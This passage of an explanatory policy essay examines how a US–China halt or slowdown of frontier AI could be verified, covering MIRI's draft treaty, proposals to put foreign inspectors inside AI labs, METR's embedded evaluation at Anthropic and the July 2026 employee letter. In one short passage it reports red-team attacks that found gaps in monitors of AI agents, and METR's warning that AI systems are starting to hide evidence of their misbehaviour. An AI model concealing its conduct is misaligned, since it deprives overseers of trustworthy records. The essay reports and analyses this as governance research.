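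Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on chips would otherwise fail within years and that the ban could be narrow enough to spare nearly all research outside AI. This is a good argument for some kind of ban, but MIRI admits it does not yet have a precise definition of the research it would restrict. Until someone writes one, neither researchers nor inspectors can know what is banned.

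#### When AI systems do the research

Watching a few thousand people works only while people do most of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that AI systems will be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Inspectors would have to check how existing models were being used on every cluster large enough to matter, and users might disguise forbidden requests as permitted ones.

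Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But the draft allows companies to keep using existing models partly because those of August 2025 seemed unable to advance AI research substantially by themselves. If models gain that ability before governments sign, those left running could continue the research the treaty bans.

### Countries that stay out and groups that hide

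Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore need to bring other countries into the treaty or prevent them from building advanced AI.

Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. In a post about such countries, MIRI suggests that members also ban imports of AI services from them. It argues that no outsider could produce advanced chips if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, and that outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out.

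A few experts could help an outside country make rapid progress, so the coalition would also try to stop researchers from moving there. MIRI wants members to fund safer jobs for former AI developers and to threaten to arrest those who do banned research abroad.

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons show that this approach can work well, though not every time. MIRI credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons. North Korea withdrew and built them despite severe sanctions. MIRI considers a single country building superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so its treaty would need a better record. The narrow chip supply chain is a reason to hope for one, at least while building advanced AI still takes many chips.

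A reader of MIRI's post on covert projects asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence with chips that had lost their legal use. The author replied that chips would keep a legal market, because companies could still run existing models, and that governments would crack down on smuggling as they do with weapons materials. Few people know how to build frontier AI, and social pressure would discourage most of them from joining a cartel. These barriers look strong against a criminal group that has to recruit a whole team, but they would be weaker if a stolen model could do most of that team's work.

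Cheating by member governments is a greater danger, because they could hide chips before the treaty began. MIRI's author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. At the treaty's assumed speed, 10,000 of them working together would take about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and 500,000 would take about 23 days. The missing chips would probably belong to many owners, and the number still working should fall as they wear out. Still, before giving up its own program, a government would want to know whether the true number was closer to 10,000 or 500,000.

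A country that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. The draft allows up to 20 a year in each country, slightly more than New START did, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve every inspection unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, gives the inspected country no right to refuse, though no country has ever requested one under that treaty. The veto is a serious weakness in a treaty between two rivals who expect each other to cheat. Negotiators could remove it by changing a few words, if both governments were willing to give it up.

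### Enforcement by sanctions and force

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then require more monitoring, tell the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. If these measures failed, or in an emergency, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. The other members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. MIRI cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025 as precedents.

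MIRI calls the resulting pressure on countries to prove their compliance "verification at gunpoint". Abecassis presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent shared threat.

One objection is that the treaty could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would consider using force with or without a treaty. They think written rules would make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. Under those rules, an attacker would have to explain its target publicly, limit civilian harm and stop once the danger had passed, and the Council would review the attack afterward.

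This reply is more convincing for attacks on weak countries than for a conflict between the two leading members. China or the United States could veto any Council finding against itself, and a nuclear power might retaliate regardless of what it had signed. Strong enforcement also makes the treaty harder to join. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and chipmaking equipment. Governments that would accept a reversible halt might refuse to sign on those terms.

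### The US lead and the risk of abuse

MIRI concedes that its treaty would give up America's lead in AI, but argues that racing toward superintelligence is more dangerous and estimates the lead at only about six months. A government that expected to control superintelligence, however, might consider six months decisive.

China could have the opposite complaint, because the limits would keep its companies permanently in second place, which Salib expects China to refuse. In return, China would gain an equal vote over everyone's future AI development.

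A government could also misuse the treaty's monitoring system, which would show it who owned large numbers of chips, what they ran on them and where AI researchers worked. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that such tools could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivaled power. They propose to limit abuse by defining inspectors' powers narrowly and having several countries share control of those powers.

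MIRI's comparison depends on superintelligence being near and controllable, but MIRI argues elsewhere that its makers probably could not control it. From MIRI's point of view, the stronger defense is that surveillance is a lesser evil than extinction. People who think superintelligence is decades away have good reason to object, because they would be accepting the surveillance for little immediate benefit.

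### From a joint declaration to a full halt

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the treaty all at once. They sketch six stages, which they call a hypothetical path and not a recommendation:

1. The two leaders make a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips and researching verification.
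2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on powerful AI systems each year and warn each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment, while governments prepare for problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
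6. The world builds superintelligence safely, under continued international monitoring.

The first two stages would prepare for verification without requiring either country to stop anything. That makes them politically easier, but completing them would be little evidence of whether the countries would accept the fourth stage. A gradual approach would also give governments time to hide chips. In his talk, Scher worried that a government expecting inspectors in a year might build a secret data center first.

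### Will now, verification later

MIRI believes its draft treaty would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but says that advances in AI could make it less effective and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. It describes verification as "more blocked on political will rather than physical impossibility, at least for now". It assumes that leaders who shared its view of the danger would accept fairly invasive inspections and spend billions of dollars to improve them.

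MIRI campaigns for a halt, so it has an incentive to believe one could work. Its claim of sufficiency also covers the parts Scher considers doubtful, especially the research ban and the search for small data centers. The claim is best read as meaning that very frightened governments, like those in the two-state game, would consider the remaining risk smaller than the risk of racing.

Lack of political will seems to be the main obstacle for now. Declared chips could be shut down if they couldn't be adequately checked, so better checks would mainly make the treaty cheaper. Its authors judge that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. Scher also named political will first when listing what the treaty still lacked.

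Verification could become harder within a few years. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, the treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and 0.2 after four to keep the same margin of safety. According to MIRI, one H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PCs, so 0.2 of an H100 is roughly one home computer. Scher and colleagues oppose monitoring home computers and doubt that it would be possible.

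More political will could make up for some of the lost time. Frightened governments could shut down chip factories or destroy existing AI chips. MIRI considered these measures but left them out of the draft because it thought monitoring would be enough. Even they would not help much once dangerous AI could run on ordinary computers. MIRI thinks a crisis or near miss might suddenly produce the political will for a halt. If that takes several years, inspectors may no longer be able to police a halt by the time leaders want one.

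## The proposal to place foreign inspectors inside AI companies

MIRI's draft treaty would station American and Chinese auditors in former frontier AI companies as one safeguard among many. In August 2026, Choussat and Khoja proposed a system built entirely around such inspectors. Under their plan, called "whole-lab inspection", the United States and China would give each other's inspectors broad physical access to AI companies and read-only access to their digital records. Their article makes the most direct case that only political will is missing, because the plan requires no new technology.

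### What inspectors could see and do

Inspectors would work alongside staff in offices and data centers, question employees and examine the machines. They could also read company messages, work logs, code and records of which jobs ran on which chips. Choussat and Khoja think companies could arrange this easily, since most already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log experiments. AI agents could search this material and pass anything suspicious to a human.

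With read-only access, inspectors could not stop a training run, change code or delete a model. If they found a breach, they would have to tell their government, which would decide how to respond. Choussat and Khoja sometimes write as if inspectors would impose limits themselves, for instance by preventing AI systems from starting training runs. But the company would have to build that restriction, and inspectors would check that it worked.

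Choussat and Khoja care most about the limit on AI systems that design their own successors without human direction. To police it, inspectors would start with the jobs using the most compute and check whether each was research on more capable models. They would also track how long AI agents worked unattended and how much compute the company used to run models internally.

Inspectors could also police post-training, the further training that gives a basic model new skills or better behavior. They would test a model before and after this training and check which skills the training data targeted. Safety training and specialized scientific work could continue if they did not raise general capabilities much.

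These rules are for a slowdown, but even under a halt, inspectors would have to judge whether permitted safety training had made a model more capable as a side effect.

### The argument in four steps

Choussat and Khoja's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. People with broad access to AI companies can catch violations at known sites.
2. Chip makers' records, satellite images and electricity use can reveal large hidden sites.
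3. Each country can tolerate losing its companies' secrets to inspectors, because a rival state can steal them anyway.
4. Therefore the two countries could verify limits on AI development now, if they wanted to.

The proposal's supporters do not expect this arrangement to last forever. They think inspectors could support many years of delay while engineers develop better verification methods. They also expect political will to appear suddenly if AI causes mass unemployment or puts weapons of mass destruction within many people's reach. The United States could then slow its own companies and offer China a reciprocal audit.

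### Evaluators inside Anthropic

No rival states have tried whole-lab inspection, but AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators from their own side. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that evaluators wanted this access because tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise while a company is still developing the model or using it internally. Apollo Research is an evaluator and hopes to do this work.

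Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a US nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In the autumn Anthropic went further. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch models in training, follow decisions and talk to staff. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, or about $400 million a year combined. That is far more than the few million dollars that funders had put into tamper-resistant monitoring hardware.

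In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with similar access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can make them redact confidential details.

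The team's main findings came out on November 5. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. The team conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

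*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the evaluators learned when unreleased models became available to Anthropic's employees. Inspectors would need this kind of information during a halt, and satellites could not supply it. The evaluators also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In its private report, Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

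METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagrees with the company in finding it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. A small team with good access can evidently learn things that a company has not told the public.

The same work also showed how much control the company kept, since Anthropic could decline individual requests and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on a report that Anthropic had written. Deeper access gave METR's evaluators more to say that Anthropic did not want to publish.

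Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had listed compute allocation among three things the public should be able to track, and said that outside evaluators would monitor such measures. Inspectors enforcing a halt that let safety research continue would need to know how a company divided its compute, so they could not let the company drop this check.

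Critics doubt that evaluators on these terms can restrain a company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is socially close to people at AI companies and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges wrote before the November findings, which weaken the suggestion that METR would be lenient with Anthropic. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says more generally that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions.

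Anthropic's willingness to admit METR is weak evidence that the United States would admit Chinese inspectors, or that China would admit American ones. Anthropic chose evaluators it trusted and controlled what information left the company. METR also promises to keep what it learns secret, whereas a Chinese inspector's job would be to report it to Beijing. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and that they refer to it by a codename.

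### Catching violations at known sites

Inspectors could easily spot a large training run at a site they could enter. It would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and they could read the logs and watch the machines. The small experiments behind many algorithmic advances would be much harder to detect.

Suppose a company's employees and AI agents start a million computing jobs a day, ten of which are forbidden research. Inspectors examine 5,000 jobs a day, chosen at random. At ten minutes per job, this would take about 100 full-time inspectors. They would have a 5% chance of picking a forbidden job on any one day and a 99% chance within 100 days. But if the researchers disguised their work so well that inspectors recognized only one forbidden job in ten, the chance of catching them within 100 days would fall to 39%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that disguise is a bigger problem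 than the volume of work. Inspectors can handle the volume by staying longer or hiring more people, but to see through disguise they need to understand the research as well as the company does.

Choussat and Khoja would have inspectors use companies' existing monitoring systems, which have gaps. METR lists two exercises in 2026, at Anthropic and OpenAI, in which one or two outside researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents for misbehavior. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. METR also warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, so an inspector's records could be misleading even if the company was honest.

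A government intent on cheating could even order a company to falsify its logs. Inspectors could guard against this by comparing the logs with evidence the company did not control, such as hashes from network taps. That check would depend on the unfinished technology that whole-lab inspection was supposed to make unnecessary.

Inspectors and their hosts may also disagree about what honest records show. METR's benchmark analysis put the speedup at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If a slowdown treaty had capped the speedup at 1.5, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This would be less of a problem under a halt, because inspectors would mainly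 look for training that should not be happening at all.

### Hidden sites and classified work

Choussat and Khoja's confidence in auditing chip makers is reasonable for new chips, but not for those China already has. Inspectors inside AI companies could help a little, because they might notice if leading researchers disappeared or someone copied a model to an unknown site. Those clues would become rarer as AI systems took over the research.

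Classified work is a more immediate problem, and Choussat and Khoja do not explain how to handle it. If armed forces and intelligence agencies run classified work on a company's chips, neither government will want the other's inspectors to read it. But if the treaty exempts classified work, a government can cheat by classifying a forbidden training run.

The two countries could agree on a small exempt site and count the chips going in. A limit of 1,000 H100s would stretch a training run of 10^26 FLOP to about four years, though better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. Military leaders would probably consider 1,000 chips far too low. Political leaders could overrule them, as Gorbachev's Politburo overruled the Soviet generals, but only if the political leaders cared more about the halt than about secret military AI.

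### The difference between theft and access

Choussat and Khoja base their argument about secrets on how badly AI companies keep them. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign government can bribe or coerce insiders and hack the companies' networks. If one country raced ahead, they argue, its discoveries would leak to its rival.

They are probably right that a determined state can steal a great deal, but a thief gets fragments, often late, and may not know which ones matter. Inspectors would see the whole research program as it happened and could ask employees to explain it. Choussat and Khoja's comparison with nuclear inspections, meant to show that rivals can tolerate inspectors, is weakest here. An inspector who counted Russian warheads under New START did not learn how to build a better warhead, whereas one who reads an AI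 company's code might learn how to build a better AI system.

Anthropic evidently thinks it still has secrets worth keeping. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa recounts that co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them on the same grounds but admitted that they made the findings harder to check. The redactions show that a company sympathetic to a slowdown would not willingly publish this information, though Beijing may already have it, since the Chinese government is better at spying than most other AI developers.

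A halt would reduce the value of research secrets, since neither country could use them while it complied. The secrets would regain their value as soon as the halt collapsed, and the country that had been ahead would have lost more of its advantage. This gives the United States a reason to refuse, and it could be one of the treaty's attractions for China.

Inspectors would also learn how to damage what they saw. Choussat and Khoja propose that if either country refused or withdrew access, the other could slow its AI development through export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. A government that expected such attacks would be foolish to let the likely attacker tour its data centers and copy its network logs. The threat meant to make countries accept inspectors also gives them a reason to keep inspectors out. This is a harsher version of Daley's argument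 that fear of spying and demands for checks reinforce each other.

### Whom the inspectors would answer to

Foreign inspectors would avoid METR's problem of being too close to the company. Chinese officials at an American AI company, for example, would have strong reasons to search thoroughly for violations. But a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens and organizations to assist state intelligence work, so Washington would have to assume that every inspector was also a spy. Beijing could object to American inspectors on similar grounds, because the CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

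The same formal access would also produce more information in the United States than in China. An American engineer who suspected a violation could talk to an inspector, a journalist or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer who volunteered information to an American official might be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. American inspectors in Shenzhen could read the same kinds of logs as Chinese inspectors in San Francisco, but they would get much less help from the people who wrote them. Legal protection for employees who cooperate would narrow this difference only if they trusted it.

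### When refusing access is a lack of will

Choussat and Khoja could answer many of these objections by saying that a sufficiently frightened government would accept the risks. That is true, but this answer makes their claim hard to refute, because they can count any refusal of inspectors as a lack of political will.

The two-state game shows why the label is partly arbitrary. Let s be the harm a state suffers from admitting inspectors, beyond what spies would have done anyway. If the rival has a 50% chance of cheating and inspectors would catch 90% of cheating, the risk of undetected cheating is 5%. With the earlier values, signing is worth 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × (−10) − s, or 5.2 − s. A state that values the race at 3 signs only if s is no more than 2.2.

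If s is 4, the state refuses. It would change its answer if engineers invented a method that revealed less and cut s to 2, or if campaigners convinced its leaders that the race was worth only 1. Choussat and Khoja would blame the original refusal on a lack of will, and Harack and colleagues would blame the same decision on a lack of suitable hardware. Which is the bigger obstacle depends on how far research could realistically lower s and how far persuasion could lower the value of the race.

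A state that values the race at 7 is a clearer case, because it would refuse even if inspection did it no harm. An outsider could try to identify such a state by offering a check that reveals very little, such as power meters on data centers that are supposed to be switched off. A government that accepted the meters but refused the inspectors would probably be protecting its secrets. If it refused both, concern for its secrets would not explain the refusal well.

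## The July 2026 letter from AI company employees and the case for preparing first

Choussat and Khoja would send in inspectors now and let engineers improve the tools later. In a July 2026 letter, employees of the leading AI companies instead asked for the means of slowing AI to be built first, and left open whether anyone should use them.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic reported on June 4, in *When AI builds itself*, that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. It warned that AI systems may become able to design and build their own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement, and that people could lose control of AI developed this way.

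Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same, and if there were systems to confirm that they had and that nobody was using the pause to secretly get ahead. Companies in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and somebody would have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but it argues that this would mostly change which company led.

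Anthropic is pessimistic about verifying compliance. It argues that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continued in secret might take the lead. It cites the INF Treaty as proof that states can verify difficult agreements, but says such verification systems took decades to build and "We don't have that long." The treaty's history is more encouraging, since Sandia's factory sensor was usable after about three years.

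Critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The company had confidentially filed to go public three days before the statement, and it released a more capable model five days after the statement. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Outlook Business that Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take". In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes Anthropic's willingness to take part as vague. It also casts doubt on whether anyone could verify a pause while companies train models in private data centers and military AI moves onto classified networks, and notes that the Trump administration had not supported the proposal.

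Anthropic's offer requires nothing of the company until the verification systems exist, so nobody can tell yet whether Anthropic means it. A working system would test the offer, so even its critics have a reason to want one.

### What the employees asked for

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 28 follows similar reasoning. Its signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun human control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government back international work to "develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated.

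The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir posted as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reported 1,376 by mid-August. A rough count from the first evening, relayed by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore better evidence of what company leaders will accept than of a staff revolt.

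The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although Deseret News described the letter as a request to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026)). The signatories' published comments show how much they disagree about the need for a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate one to survive, while Gao's colleague Dean Ball did not know whether one would ever be necessary. Both could sign the letter because it does not take a position on whether a slowdown will be needed.

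Nate Soares of MIRI considered the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but said it played down the danger. He also doubted that security measures would help once recursive self-improvement had begun. thezvi agreed that the wording was soft but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. The soft wording matters to anyone who hopes the letter is a step toward a halt, because the more than a thousand insiders who signed it agreed that the tools are missing but did not say they would support a halt if the tools existed.

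### A program for building the tools

In August the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, responded to the letter with 23 recommendations. It considers the risks of automated AI research plausible but uncertain, and proposes conditional pacing. The government would set thresholds in advance for which research activities were too dangerous. If companies crossed one, it would encourage them to move staff and compute to safety research or to products for customers. The proposal is far from a halt, since AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

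Six of the recommendations concern verification. The main one is to create a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would fund engineers, lend them hardware and coordinate the construction of a data center whose work outsiders could verify. Hardware is a bottleneck because one rack of advanced servers can cost more than $3 million, and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. People are also scarce, with barely 50 worldwide working on technical verification by an optimistic count.

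The institute also proposes a contest in which teams receive small clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. A team could win a prize by breaking its agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken its own. The contest would provide some of the hostile testing that existing prototypes lack. The federal research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation would run their own programs, and intelligence agencies would look for foreign chips without the other country's help. CAISI would receive at least $84 million a year for all of its work, not only verification.

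The United States would also use its AI dialogue with China to prepare. The institute suggests that the two countries develop common guidelines for managing the risks of automated research. They could also start discussing which verification tools to use, and whether to inspect each other or rely on a third party. Neither topic requires promising to stop anything, so Washington could raise both without deciding whether it wants a halt. But the institute also wants to lengthen the US lead, which it puts at about eight months. It thinks much tighter export controls would add several months. It also cites an industry estimate that the lead could grow by about seven months if Chinese companies could no longer train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. In the best case, it says, US policies might extend the lead to more than two years. It expects a longer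 lead to give Washington leverage, but Beijing might see the controls as a reason to distrust the talks.

The institute argues that, without better tools, a reliable international agreement would need large-scale inspections or data-center shutdowns. It warns that "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Alignment pessimists who want a halt would not mind that outcome. The crude methods available today suit a halt better than a slowdown, and much of the proposed research would help governments avoid stopping. The research could still help bring about a halt by making it less disruptive, since hospitals and businesses could keep their AI services.

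### Limiting American companies first

The AI Futures Project answered the letter in early August with *How to pace the US frontier*. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already make American companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation". They spent less than a week on the proposals and call them tentative. They would start with the simplest option in the table below and work toward the more demanding ones, choosing either the second or the third.

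| Option | Example of the rule | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | Nobody is improving frontier models |
| Fixed shares of compute | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How each company divides its compute |
| Older models for research | AI systems may help with AI research only nine months after their training ended | Which models do the research |
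| Risk ceiling | Each company stays below a 1% existential risk per month | The company's models, plans and safeguards |

The first option is a pause in one country. The second would leave 5% of compute for improving models. A company with a million H100-equivalents would have 50,000 for that purpose, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in under ten months at the rate used earlier.

Under the second option, companies would have to publish their safety research, including most of the code. Auditors would not then need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used its safety share to improve its models would be giving the results to its competitors. A halt also raises the problem of judging which projects are really about safety, but publishing the research during a halt would give any useful discovery to secret projects too.

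The monthly risk limit allows more risk than it seems to. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach about 40% after 17 months. Lifland and colleagues use a similar figure in their example, where developing AI at full speed would carry a 75% risk. They acknowledge that their monthly limit is enormous compared with safety standards for aircraft. An alignment pessimist could reasonably see that as an argument for a halt.

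All four options are easier to enforce than a treaty because the companies are subject to US law. The government could give auditors the same access as employees, protect whistleblowers and impose heavy penalties. The Institute for Progress is much more cautious about slowing AI, but it agrees that domestic enforcement may not need new technology.

The usual objection is that China would overtake the United States. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Much of China's progress comes from distillation and algorithms discovered in the United States. If Chinese companies advanced at half their usual speed without this help, they would take a year to close a six-month gap. American companies could also use the time to protect their models from theft.

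A year might allow some useful safety work, but MIRI thinks a halt may need to last decades. Lifland and colleagues would let American companies speed up again if China were about to take the lead. They hope China would adopt limits of its own, and think an international agreement could gain years or decades.

Washington doesn't need verification to pause its own companies. Its failure to do so is only weak evidence that it would refuse a joint halt, because a president unwilling to risk stopping alone might still agree to stop if China did too.

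### Plan A

In July, the AI Futures Project had already described an international agreement in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this strategy as a recommendation, not a forecast, and calls it Plan A, the name Greenblatt uses for a similar strategy.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains the steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides audit. They raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts. Those systems work on alignment under close guard until researchers trust the results enough to go further.

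By the scenario's estimates, the two governments would find 98.5% of existing chips, and a country would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with the rest. If China had two million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be 30,000, more than the hidden cluster of 20,000 considered earlier. Public estimates of China's stock are too rough to reveal a gap that small, so finding 98.5% would depend on company records and access that neither government has today.

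Idle chips create another danger, because if the agreement collapsed, both countries could immediately start training with the computing power they had built up. The scenario therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", its term for an arrangement in which much of that computing power would be lost if the deal ended.

*AI 2040* has the rival governments behave realistically but, as Alexander explains, assumes that America will be wise. In a Lawfare podcast, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that the scenario takes the adoption of its policies for granted. He defended this as a way to find out whether a plan still works when someone spells out every step. That is a fair test, but it doesn't explain how the political will would arise. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that sharing algorithms and letting Chinese companies catch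 up would appeal to Beijing but probably make the deal unacceptable in Washington.

The scenario's supplements also include Plan S, a stricter alternative closer to a halt. In a forum discussion, the AI Futures Project said Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". A commenter in that discussion argued for preparing strict plans even though the political will for them is missing, because a sudden political shift is one of the likelier ways for humanity to get lucky.

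### An interim deal before a durable one

If political will arrives suddenly, governments may not have time to work out a full treaty. A president who became frightened of superintelligence might spend a few weeks negotiating an interim deal with China, meant to last about three months. Both countries would watch the few data centers capable of the most dangerous work, using spies, satellites, export records and inspectors. They would use the three months to develop better tools and negotiate a durable agreement.

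Planning for an interim deal changes which preparations are urgent. A frightened government could spend hundreds of times more on verification than funders do now, so some of the elaborate hardware could wait. Officials would first need verification methods they already understood, lists of large data centers, draft terms and a plan in case the talks failed.

Weaker checks can also be enough for a short deal. A hidden cluster of 20,000 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, roughly an eighth of what it could do in two years. But three months is probably too short to build the missing tools. Even optimists expect that to take several months, and others expect one to two years. The governments would therefore have to keep renewing the deal, and each renewal would give a cheater more time. In Gan's example, cooperation breaks down after about 19 months, which leaves little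 time for engineering delays.

### Preparation or postponement

Asking for tools is an easy way to appear responsible. The July letter sets no deadline or budget, and it does not specify a level of danger at which development should slow. A company or government that does not want a halt could ask for better verification indefinitely, much as American opponents of a nuclear test ban kept finding new objections.

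Waiting also makes verification harder. The Institute for Progress thinks training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, rather than the threefold used earlier. At the tenfold rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in one year, instead of in about two years at the threefold rate. A two-year research program could produce excellent monitors for large data centers just as dangerous work moved to smaller ones.

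Supporters of preparing first argue that leaders who want a halt but have no tools to verify it will get a bad deal or none. They might have to choose between shutting down most AI services, giving a rival's inspectors almost unlimited access, and accepting a promise without verification, as in the Biological Weapons Convention. Lifland and colleagues expect that an international pause without preparation might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips. Harack and colleagues argue that investing in verification now can change what is politically possible later, and Sandia's early work on the INF sensor supports their argument.

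This is a strong argument for starting early on work that money cannot speed up in a crisis, such as registering chips before their locations become unknown. It is a weaker argument for delaying a halt, because people who are pessimistic about alignment may prefer a costly shutdown to no halt at all.

Companies and governments could show they are preparing in good faith by saying now what they would do once the tools worked. Anthropic's conditional offer does this in part, but it doesn't name the level of danger that would trigger a pause. Washington could also begin with a small limit that needs no Chinese cooperation. Lifland and colleagues suggest a trial in which companies devote 5–20% of their compute to safety research. At 5%, the trial would reduce the American lead only slightly, so a government that refused it could not plausibly blame the difficulty of inspecting China.

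## The September 2026 calls for a slowdown and the Trump–Xi summit

In autumn 2026, the US and Chinese governments had a good opportunity to adopt a small limit on AI, or at least to start negotiating one. AI agents had recently broken into outside computer systems, the heads of rival companies were publicly asking for slower progress, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met twice within two months with AI on the agenda. The governments' response is the most recent evidence of who has the political will to restrain AI, and how much.

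### The Hugging Face attack and a resignation

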